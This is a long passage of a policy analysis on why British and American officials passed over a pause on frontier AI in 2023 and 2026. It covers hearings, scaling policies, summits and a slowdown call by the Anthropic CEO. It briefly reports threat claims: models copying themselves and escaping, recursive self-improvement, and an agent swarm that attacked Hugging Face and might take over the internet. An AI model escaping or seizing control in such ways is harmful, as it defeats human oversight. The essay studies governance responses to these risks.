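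Ministers cited existential risk from artificial general intelligence as an example of a "high impact but low probability" risk, and proposed that a central government team monitor such risks. Monitoring is a reasonable first response to an unlikely danger, but it would not have given ministers a way to stop a training run if the team became alarmed.

The British government had proposed a pro-innovation framework in 2022, before the letter, and more than 130 organizations and individuals had responded to it. Its growth motive and its belief that catastrophe was unlikely therefore predate both the campaign for a pause and the first scaling policy.

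Neither motive had yet been tested against a specific proposal to stop. Ministers' answers to MPs and peers who raised the letter that spring and summer are better evidence than the white paper, because ministers had to either give a reason or avoid giving one. If a minister cited growth before September, that would connect the motive to the refusal. If a minister showed interest in a moratorium, that would support the scaling-policy explanation, because the policies could then have reduced that interest later.

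### Two senators reject a moratorium

American legislators did discuss the letter before September. On 16 May 2023 a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, put in the record a memorandum that the Future of Life Institute had written the day before.

The transcript, published as the US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that the moratorium came up only near the end of a hearing of almost three hours. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, described the letter as a call to stop "any further AI development" for six months and asked the witnesses whether it was right. Marcus corrected him, saying the letter concerned only systems like GPT-5. Marcus himself preferred to delay the release of models to 100 million people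 or more until developers had made a good case that they were safe.

Altman asked what would happen when the six months ended. He wanted standards that a model must pass before training, "not a calendar-clock pause". Montgomery was not sure a pause was practical. Hawley suggested that a pause might give people time to develop safety standards, then turned to a different idea, letting people harmed by AI sue the companies.

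Blumenthal, a Democrat, then said that "the world won't wait". Scientists elsewhere would not pause, he said, and adversaries were moving ahead. He supported safeguards but would be "very, very worried" about "a flat stop sign". Cory Booker, another Democrat, said "there will be no pause" because no body could enforce one. Marcus, the only witness who had signed the letter calling for a pause, agreed that a pause was unrealistic and said he had signed to draw attention to the problems.

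Under the rule for telling assessment from dismissal, Blumenthal and Booker dismissed the pause, because each gave a reason in a few sentences and neither worked out what a pause would do or how it might operate. The Future of Life Institute had asked every frontier AI developer to pause, but Blumenthal assumed that other countries would refuse and did not ask whether the United States could persuade them. Altman had given the senators some reason to think it might when he argued earlier in the hearing that American power over the chip supply chain could help Washington set international standards. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, but nobody connected his argument to the pause.

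Booker's objection has a similar gap, because it is much stronger against an international pause than a national one. He had argued for a new AI agency that same morning. Congress could have given such an agency the power to enforce a pause on American companies, but the agency could not have enforced one abroad.

Two senators' remarks at one hearing show that fear of rivals and doubt about enforcement were enough for some influential legislators to reject a pause four months before the first scaling policy. The two senators do not, however, speak for the US government.

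The scaling-policy explanation could be broadened to include Altman's testimony at that hearing, though neither Blumenthal nor Booker cited his proposal when they rejected a pause. Altman proposed licenses for models above some threshold of compute or capability, with tests for dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and escaping. He also expected that developers would sometimes find something they did not understand and "really do need to take a pause", though he saw no such need yet. His testimony contained most of the elements of a scaling policy, including the conditional pause. If senators found this approach a satisfactory alternative to a moratorium, it could have begun to displace one before any company published a policy. The closest either senator came to citing it was Blumenthal's preference for "safeguards and protections" over a stop sign, but senators had favored safeguards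 in general long before they met Altman.

### How a pause entered British guidance

British officials may have known about responsible scaling policies before Anthropic published its own on 19 September 2023, so that date is only a rough dividing line in Britain. METR had introduced the idea earlier that year. Donelan asked leading companies to publish their safety policies in September, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, and the government later described her request as covering nine areas, including responsible scaling. Officials therefore either took up the idea within 11 days of Anthropic's publication or already knew about it from drafts and conversations. Private advice might have influenced them during the summer, but it is unlikely to have influenced a white paper they published in March.

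In the October paper's section on scaling, the UK government advised developers to prepare to "pause training runs or reduce access to deployed models" if a model reached a risk threshold before the agreed safeguards were in place. Preparing could include warning customers that they might lose access. Officials also suggested setting cautious thresholds, so that developers would not overshoot the dangerous ones, and recommended that developers tell the authorities when a model reached a threshold. Before training a model, a developer could explain to the government why the run's risk was acceptable.

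Officials also gave a reason for halting development as well as release: a dangerous model can leak or be stolen even if the company never sells it. This is one of the main arguments for preferring a pause in training to Marcus's delay in deployment.

The halt in the October paper is still very different from the one in the letter. The letter asked every laboratory to stop at once, whatever its models could do. Under the October advice, a single company would stop when its own model crossed a threshold the company had set, and would start again when its safeguards were ready. The government would hear about the halt but could not order it. Officials called the paper a "potential menu", said it was not government policy, and thought companies were best placed to judge which practices applied to them.

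To show that this advice replaced a broader pause, a critic would need an earlier British paper that treated one as an option. The white paper's framework contained no pause, so between March and October the government's published papers moved from no pause to a voluntary and conditional one. This is closer to what Holden Karnofsky hoped for, that scaling policies would make a pause more familiar, than to what critics feared.

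Critics can reasonably reply that officials may have listed a moratorium among the options for the summit during the summer, then dropped it once a company-run version became available. The October advice would read the same whether the government had abandoned a stronger idea or never had one.

The same paper is better evidence that officials considered the companies' voluntary promises incomplete. Many leading companies had committed in July to six of its nine processes, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and labeling AI-generated material. Officials wrote that managing the risks would "likely require further measures", and they added responsible capability scaling, monitoring for misuse and auditing of training data. These are also practices for companies to carry out, so the government responded to gaps in the voluntary promises by suggesting more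 of them. Officials who reason this way can keep finding gaps without ever considering a power to make companies stop.

Officials may also have overestimated how many companies had adopted the approach. The government's press release said that several companies were "already putting into action" responsible capability scaling, but only Anthropic had published a policy of this kind by the end of September. In the experiments by Malhotra and his colleagues, substitution depended on people believing that nearly every company in an industry was taking part. It could therefore have begun in Britain sooner than the number of published policies suggests, although "several" is well short of nearly every company.

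### Bletchley and the House of Lords

The Bletchley Declaration, which governments published five days after the October paper, does not contain even a conditional halt. The signatories said developers have a particular responsibility to test their systems, and recommended that countries consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. Britain had just recommended that companies set thresholds for stopping, but the declaration from the summit it hosted included none.

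Either Britain did not propose the idea to the other governments or they did not accept it. The omission is evidence against the claim that scaling policies had already become an international substitute for a pause, because governments that relied on them had good reason to endorse them. But the evidence is weak, since a text that 28 countries and the EU must all accept tends to stay general, and company thresholds were a very new idea.

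Pressure from within Parliament was pushing ministers further from a pause. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee started work on 7 July 2023, before the first scaling policy, and reported on 2 February 2024, after Bletchley, according to Parliament's record of the committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). The committee concluded that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should do more to promote opportunities, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The peers warned that Britain would otherwise fall behind its competitors, lose influence and come to depend on foreign technology companies. Antoniou (2024), in *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report*, summarizes the complaint as a "disproportionate emphasis on AI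 safety".

Three months after the summit, influential peers thought that ministers had already done too much about extreme risks. Their arguments about growth and competitiveness resemble those in the white paper of March 2023, and their committee thought existential risks very unlikely in the next few years. The peers still had these older reasons for passing over a pause, which can explain why they did not want more restrictive measures even if company thresholds did not reassure them.

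Ministers also gained a second possible substitute for a pause in October 2023. Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on the 26th, one day before the government published its advice on scaling. The government's response to the white paper consultation, also titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, described the institute as the first government-backed organization of its kind in the world. If ministers became less willing to consider a pause after that month, the institute could be the reason as easily as the scaling policies. Their effects are hard to separate by date, so a researcher would need papers in which officials say which one reassured them.

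### How each cause fares

| Cause | Before September 2023 | From September 2023 to February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling policies | Fail the hoop test of timing, unless drafts or private advice reached officials earlier | Pass it: British officials knew of the policies. No smoking gun |
| Competition with China | Passes in the Senate, where Blumenthal gives it as his reason | Little new evidence: the Lords committee worried about competitors in general |
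| Economic growth | Passes in Britain as a motive, though ministers had not yet tied it to a pause | Passes: the Lords committee wanted more attention to opportunities |
| Lobbying | Passes the hoop test of contact. No text shows that a company changed an official's mind | Passes the same test: companies contributed to the October paper |
| Doubt about enforcement | Passes in the Senate, where Booker gives it as his reason | No clear evidence either way |
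| Disbelief in the danger | Passes in Britain, less clearly in the Senate | Passes for the Lords committee, less clearly for ministers |
| The Paris summit | Fails: it took place in 2025 | Fails for the same reason |

The table leaves out weak public pressure as an explanation because these texts offer little evidence for or against it. Polls that spring already showed that the public favored a pause, but neither Blumenthal nor Booker mentioned public opinion when they rejected the idea of a pause.

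The hearing provides some evidence for lobbying. Blumenthal thanked the witnesses for having met senators privately, and Booker referred to his own earlier conversations with Altman. Both of the senators who rejected a pause had therefore spoken privately with the head of a company that it would have stopped. But their reasons differed from Altman's. He questioned what a pause would achieve, while they doubted that others would stop or could be made to. Blumenthal also had another source for his fear of adversaries, as he said there had been many classified briefings on AI in the Armed Services Committee, of which he was a member.

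In Britain, ministers wrote in the white paper that industry had praised their approach and strongly supported starting without legislation. This shows that companies had access and liked the result. Ministers might still have made the same choice without them, since a government that puts growth first is likely to reach that position on its own and then welcome the praise.

In the Senate, inattention is a better description than disbelief. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which were Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". The senators spent most of the morning on elections, privacy, copyright and employment. Near the end, Marcus remarked that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk", while Altman thought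 the emphasis on current risks was appropriate. Blumenthal did not dismiss greater dangers, and added that they might be closer than many people realized. But a moratorium meant to prevent a catastrophe was bound to seem excessive at a hearing mostly about other harms.

### Origin and persistence

The texts from before September 2023 are fairly good evidence of where the objections to a pause came from. British ministers had economic reasons to avoid restrictions and thought the worst outcomes improbable. Blumenthal feared that adversaries would continue, and Booker saw no way to enforce a pause. Published scaling policies cannot have caused these objections, which predate them.

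The policies may still have had an effect later, because governments can start neglecting an option for one reason and continue for another. The best case for the scaling-policy explanation rests on how much British ministers' attention to the danger grew during 2023. In March they treated existential risk as improbable and as a matter for a monitoring team. By November they had organized an international summit on frontier AI and signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for catastrophe. If they had ignored a pause mainly because they doubted the danger, they may have needed another reason as that doubt weakened. Scaling policies arrived at the right time to provide one, but so did the institute, and the growth motive had been present throughout.

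We can roughly judge how much these texts should change a critic's mind by comparing them with the imaginary June 2023 paper and 2024 memo in the previous section. Blumenthal's remark resembles the June paper, which weakened the critics' claim, though an improvised comment deserves less weight than a written decision. Britain's October paper only superficially resembles the memo that revived the claim, because it comes from a different government and does not record anyone dropping a halt. On this evidence, a critic who began at even odds should have ended the period less confident in the claim.

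### The missing papers

The lists of options that British officials prepared for the Bletchley summit between April and October 2023 could change this verdict the most. If a June list included a moratorium and an October list replaced it with company thresholds, that would show the displacement that the scaling-policy explanation requires. A note giving the thresholds as the reason for the change would be close to conclusive evidence. If no list included a moratorium, scaling policies did not displace one from the options British officials were considering for the summit.

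Donelan's September letters to the companies, and any earlier correspondence with Anthropic or ARC Evals, would show when officials first heard of responsible scaling. An exchange from April would weaken the argument from timing for everything after that month. Drafts of the October paper could also show who wrote the advice on preparing to pause. The government worked on the paper with companies, researchers and civil society groups, so the advice may have come from any of them. If an early draft gave the government power to order a halt and a later one did not, comments a company made on the paper between those drafts would be strong evidence of lobbying.

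The drafts of the summit declaration matter more than the final text because they would show whether any country proposed a halt, or thresholds that required one, and who objected. If the United States objected and mentioned China, that would support the competition explanation. An objection from a country with no frontier developer would need another explanation.

Records of Altman's private conversations with Blumenthal and Booker will be harder to obtain, because the US Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress. Interviews with the senators' staff may be the only way to learn whether a pause came up. Responses to the consultation on the British white paper should be much easier to get. Ministers had asked what was missing from their principles, and people could respond until June 2023, when the letter was already famous. Any response that proposed a pause would prove that the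 department received the idea while it was still designing its policy, and the file might include an official's comments on it.

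## A second test: how governments answered the slowdown proposals of 2026

Records of what officials privately thought in 2023 may stay closed for years, but events in September 2026 offered a second way to test the explanations. Dario Amodei, whose company had published the first responsible scaling policy, asked for AI development to slow down. If officials had ignored a pause because scaling policies reassured them, they should have become more willing to consider one when a leading author of those policies said he wanted more than the policies provided. His request should have made little difference if they feared China, wanted growth or did not believe in the danger.

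### A request to slow down, not to stop

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because companies were using it to build the next generation of models, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. In 6 to 12 months, he thought, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

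1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

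Anthropic committed itself to the first step. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) points out that the other two are requests to everyone else. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing developers, supported the call the same day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026).

None of this amounts to a pause. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A government's refusal to slow AI down is still evidence about a pause, since it would presumably refuse that too. But Amodei's position also gave officials a new reason not to study a pause, because even he, while asking them for a slowdown, opposed it. Connor Leahy had accused him in 2023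 of using a scaling policy to make a moratorium look extreme, and could make the same complaint about pacing.

Amodei also defended his opposition to the 2023 proposal. He wrote that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models of the time could not deceive or attack anyone in a significant way, and researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of later ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is fairly strong for research on how models misbehave, but weaker against the 2023 letter, which asked laboratories to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols and arranging audits. That work did not need more capable models.

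### Washington refuses

The next day, a journalist asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details. He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", and said that winning would help to address the risks.

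Trump's answer contains both the competition argument and disbelief in the danger. He also makes a third argument, that winning makes AI safer. Baroness Lloyd had said something similar about British leadership in January. An official who believes this argument sees no need to choose between safety and speed, and so has no reason to consider a pause.

The competition argument has some force against Amodei's plan, because his second step would bind companies in democracies before China had agreed to anything. Epoch AI had estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months. If American developers worked at two-thirds of their usual speed for a year while Chinese developers kept theirs, the lead would shrink to three months. Amodei thought coordination could provide more time without the United States losing its lead, and he wanted tighter chip controls and action against distillation,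 in which one developer trains its model on another's outputs. But *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that he told CBS the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China did not slow down.

Other senior Republicans gave similar reasons. House Speaker Mike Johnson first said that AI needed "some guardrails" and that he wanted to bring the industry's leaders together. Two days later he said that a moratorium was impossible without losing the competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI laboratories to answer for what they create, but thought it important to stay ahead of China.

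Johnson's remark about self-regulation is the closest any senior American official came to the scaling-policy explanation. Someone who believes companies can regulate themselves has a reason to think a moratorium unnecessary. But Johnson made the remark three days after the heads of several leading companies had asked for outside help, which had made that belief harder to hold. Having already decided against a moratorium because of China, he may have needed something to offer people worried about AI.

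David Sacks, by then co-chairman of a White House advisory council, also replied that if the companies did not want superintelligence, they could simply agree among themselves not to create it. Yet such an agreement might need an antitrust exemption, and the administration dismissed the companies' request for one. Sacks's reply therefore seems better suited to embarrassing the companies than to explaining why the government would not help them.

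One result does favor the scaling-policy explanation. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, called for action to slow AI down, "as the CEOs have recently acknowledged". The companies' new position apparently made it easier for him to do so. The lobbying explanation also predicts this, since a politician who hesitates to oppose an industry will speak more freely once its leaders agree with him. It was also an election year, and Jeffries did not specify what Congress should do.

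### The accord of 29 September

Sixteen days after Trump's refusal, the White House had a voluntary alternative. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed an accord with Trump covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

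The accord resembles the Seoul commitments of 2024, but it cannot have caused Trump's refusal, which came first. This order of events fits an administration that had already decided against a slowdown and then wanted something to announce. It would have been good evidence of substitution if the administration had been unsure about a slowdown and had dropped the idea after the companies offered an accord.

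Even after a government has refused a slowdown, a substitute policy can make the refusal easier to maintain. The administration can now answer questions about a slowdown by pointing to audits. Amodei wrote in November that the accord supported steps on outside evaluators similar to his own. The White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Doing so would be the second stage of Evan Hubinger's plan for scaling policies.

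### Beijing's reply and the Washington summit

China rejected the idea almost as quickly as Trump did. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper AI governance, Qi reported in the Global Times, a state newspaper. The analysts Qi interviewed thought American companies wanted to slow everyone else because Chinese models were catching up. One, Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would slow down.

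Ma was not quite right, because in November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks. However, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Such a small effect would be a problem for Sacks's suggestion that companies should slow down on their own.

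Guo's statement is weak evidence that China would refuse a joint pause. He was responding to the head of an American company, not to an offer from the American government, and that executive had also asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, attributes the reaction partly to China's fierce opposition to American containment of its economy. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), he suggests that Beijing's position could change if Chinese companies found evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

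The two governments had a chance to discuss a joint slowdown nine days later, when Xi Jinping began a state visit to Washington. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Officials had already held a first conversation about AI during that month's trade talks, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

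The summit's announced results did not include a slowdown, but they show that the two countries could agree on something about AI safety less than two weeks after both had rejected Amodei's proposal. Unless one of them proposed a joint pause at the summit, the results don't show whether they could have agreed to one.

Trump's statements around the summit are more revealing than its results. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had rejected such calls by 2 October. A joint slowdown would roughly preserve the American lead, so Trump must also have doubted that China would comply, wanted a larger lead, or seen no danger worth slowing down for. The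 last explanation is at least plausible, because he had said on 13 September that the dangers would not happen.

### What the November dialogue did

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He hoped the dialogue would prevent misunderstandings between them. The incident channel would carry warnings in both directions. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

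The missing procedure matters to a pause for the same reason as the risk thresholds that governments planned at Seoul. Officials might have considered a halt if they had been required to decide what to do after a warning, but a channel that only passes warnings on does not require that decision.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The United States had tightened restrictions on chip exports to China just before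 the meeting, and disputes over chips remained afterward, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The clearest promise was about military use of AI. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That is broader than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it limits only how armed forces use AI, so both countries can still develop it as fast as they like.

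Competition explains this pattern well, since neither side made a concession that might put it behind, but it does not explain why Xi asked for more coordination than Trump would accept. China may have wanted a say in rules that the United States would otherwise write alone, or it may have known that Trump would refuse and that asking carried no risk. Either way, American officials can no longer cite China's unwillingness to talk as a reason not to raise a joint pause.

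### Britain: a bill, a letter and a question

British legislators acted before Amodei published his essay. Alex Sobel introduced his bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September, and the letter from more than 70 MPs and peers is dated 11 September. The government's refusal may also have come before the essay, since Stan reported it on 15 September as a position the government had already stated. The refusal is therefore poor evidence of how ministers responded to the companies' change of mind.

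Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park, one of the signatories, gave ministers a better opportunity to respond. On the date of the letter, he asked in a written question what the government was discussing with other governments about international regulation of superintelligent AI. Lord Wood of Anfield replied on 28 September, more than two weeks after Amodei, Altman and Musk had called for a slowdown. In his answer, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he began with AI's potential to "improve lives and drive growth", acknowledged "serious risks", and then described Britain's policy of regulating most AI at the point of use and the AI Security Institute's work with its foreign counterparts.

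Lord Wood did not say whether Britain had discussed international rules with anyone, so the government again kept the idea off the agenda. He mentioned neither China nor the companies' scaling policies. His reasons closely resemble those in the Conservative government's white paper of March 2023, despite a change of governing party, three more summits since Bletchley and the companies' request.

Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the debate on a bill's general principles, on Friday 13 November. MPs usually have time for only the first few backbench bills on such a Friday, and a single MP can block any of the others by shouting "object". By early December the bill had not become law. Researchers can learn little from a bill blocked by an objection, because the MP who objects does not have to give a reason.

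On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for permanent human control of AI, which went further than any earlier British reply. He also warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to his office, he will use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

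The September letter had asked Burnham to use the same presidency to build "a coalition of the willing" for an agreement on superintelligence. He used the presidency as a forum but did not adopt the ban. The government's refusal in September could have been an objection only to a British statute, since Burnham prefers an international agreement to a British law and wants it to come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). But his compact, as he described it, does not prohibit anything from being built, so the government probably objects to the ban itself as well.

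### Legislators and executives

In both countries, legislators were more willing than executives to propose a halt. Sobel proposed a bill in Britain, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed one in the United States. In November the Commons business committee asked for powers to halt a model's deployment, and ministers are due to reply around mid-January 2027.

Part of the difference comes from their jobs. A backbencher who proposes a ban does not have to negotiate with Washington, find investors for data centres or meet a growth target. But Johnson, who is also a legislator, sided with the president, while Jeffries, the opposition leader, did not. Responsibility for the consequences and loyalty to a governing party seem to explain the pattern better than membership of a legislature. Neither has much to do with scaling policies, which were equally available to Johnson and Jeffries.

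### Coding the reasons

The table assigns each official's stated reason to the cause it would support if the official meant it.

| Official | Stated reason or answer | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, 13 September | The United States must stay ahead of China; the feared events won't happen | Competition and disbelief |
| Guo, 14 September | Fear-mongering and confrontation hamper governance | Unclear: disbelief, or suspicion of American motives |
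| Johnson, 15 September | A moratorium would cost the United States its edge; companies can regulate themselves | Competition, with self-regulation as a substitute |
| Bessent, September | Laboratories should be accountable, but staying ahead of China matters | Competition |
| Sacks, September | Companies can agree to stop by themselves | Self-regulation, though perhaps only as a retort |
| British government on Sobel's bill, September | The bill is not the right approach | None given |
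| Lord Wood, 28 September | AI can drive growth; existing regulators and the AI Security Institute deal with the risks | Growth, with the institute as a substitute |
| Narayan, Labour conference | Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence | None of the proposed causes: a ban would be unnecessary |
| Trump, 19 November | Global rules could constrain AI | Competition or growth |
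| Burnham, 30 November | Humans must keep control of AI | None given for leaving out a pause |

Officials in Washington cite competition most often, but the British replies do not mention it, and their clearest motive is growth. Nobody in the table cites verification, although Amodei and the employees who signed July's open letter had both raised it. Nobody cites lobbying either, but officials would be unlikely to do so even if it had influenced them.

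Trump, Johnson and Bessent belong to the same party and talk to one another, so the three rows for their statements about China are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Trump's statement deserves the most weight because he could have changed the policy, but he was answering a reporter without preparation.

The four possibilities from the discussion of process tracing give a rough idea of how much the American replies should change someone's mind about competition and scaling policies. Suppose all four are equally likely at first. If fear of China was enough on its own to stop officials from considering a pause, the probability that they would still refuse in September 2026 might be 0.8. If they would have considered a pause had scaling policies not existed, that probability might be only 0.2, since Amodei's request should have weakened their confidence in those policies. The chance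 that scaling policies were necessary to the outcome then falls from 50% to 20%.

A critic of scaling policies could cite Johnson's remark and reply that officials still trusted the companies, regardless of what Amodei wrote. Raising the second probability to 0.4 allows for this, and the chance then falls only to 33%. The critic's claim becomes less likely with either value, though it remains possible.

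### The models that Washington did withdraw

Three months before Trump refused a slowdown, his administration made Anthropic, the country's leading developer, withdraw its two most advanced models. The Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal on 12 June and let the models return on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Vonk identifies one of the models as Fable 5. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

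The order covered models that Anthropic had finished and did not forbid it to train new ones, so it was not a pause. But for 19 days the American government accepted several of the drawbacks that officials cite against a pause. It interrupted a leading company's business, risked helping competitors and intervened without a new law. The order is therefore evidence against explanations that say American officials would never restrict a frontier developer, whether because they put growth above everything else or because the industry could veto their decisions.

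Competition with China may have led the government to withdraw a model in June as well as to refuse a slowdown in September. Congress wrote export controls to keep American technology from being used against the country's security and foreign policy. An official who sees advanced AI mainly as something a rival might obtain could consistently support both decisions, because both protect the American lead. An official who feared that developers might lose control of their models would have more reason to restrict training as well.

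Officials probably believed in some dangers from frontier models, such as foreign misuse, and doubted others, since they would have had little reason to withdraw two of the models if they had thought them harmless. Campaigners who describe a pause as protection against loss of control may have been using the argument this administration found least convincing.

### From refusal in 2026 to silence in 2023

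These replies come from a different American administration and a different British governing party than the ones that first passed over a pause, but one reason persisted. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, rejected a moratorium in May 2023 because adversaries would not stop, and Trump and Johnson gave much the same reason more than three years later. If scaling policies had been the main obstacle in between, one might expect the reasons given before and after to differ more. However, Senator Cory Booker's doubt about enforcement does not appear in the official replies of 2026.

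Asking officials about a pause also changes what they say. Someone who has never thought about a pause will produce a reason when a reporter or a peer demands one, and China and growth are the easiest reasons to give. The replies of 2026 show which reasons officials found acceptable to give in public. In 2023, many of the same offices may have had no reason at all, because nobody there had considered a pause.

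The most serious objection to the test is that removing a cause does not always undo its effect. Between 2023 and 2026, governments built testing institutes, passed transparency laws and signed voluntary accords, all on the assumption that AI development would continue. If scaling policies helped to establish that assumption in 2023 and 2024, officials could have kept it out of habit after Amodei changed his mind. The test is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that scaling policies were preventing a pause in 2026 than against the claim that they had done so two years earlier.
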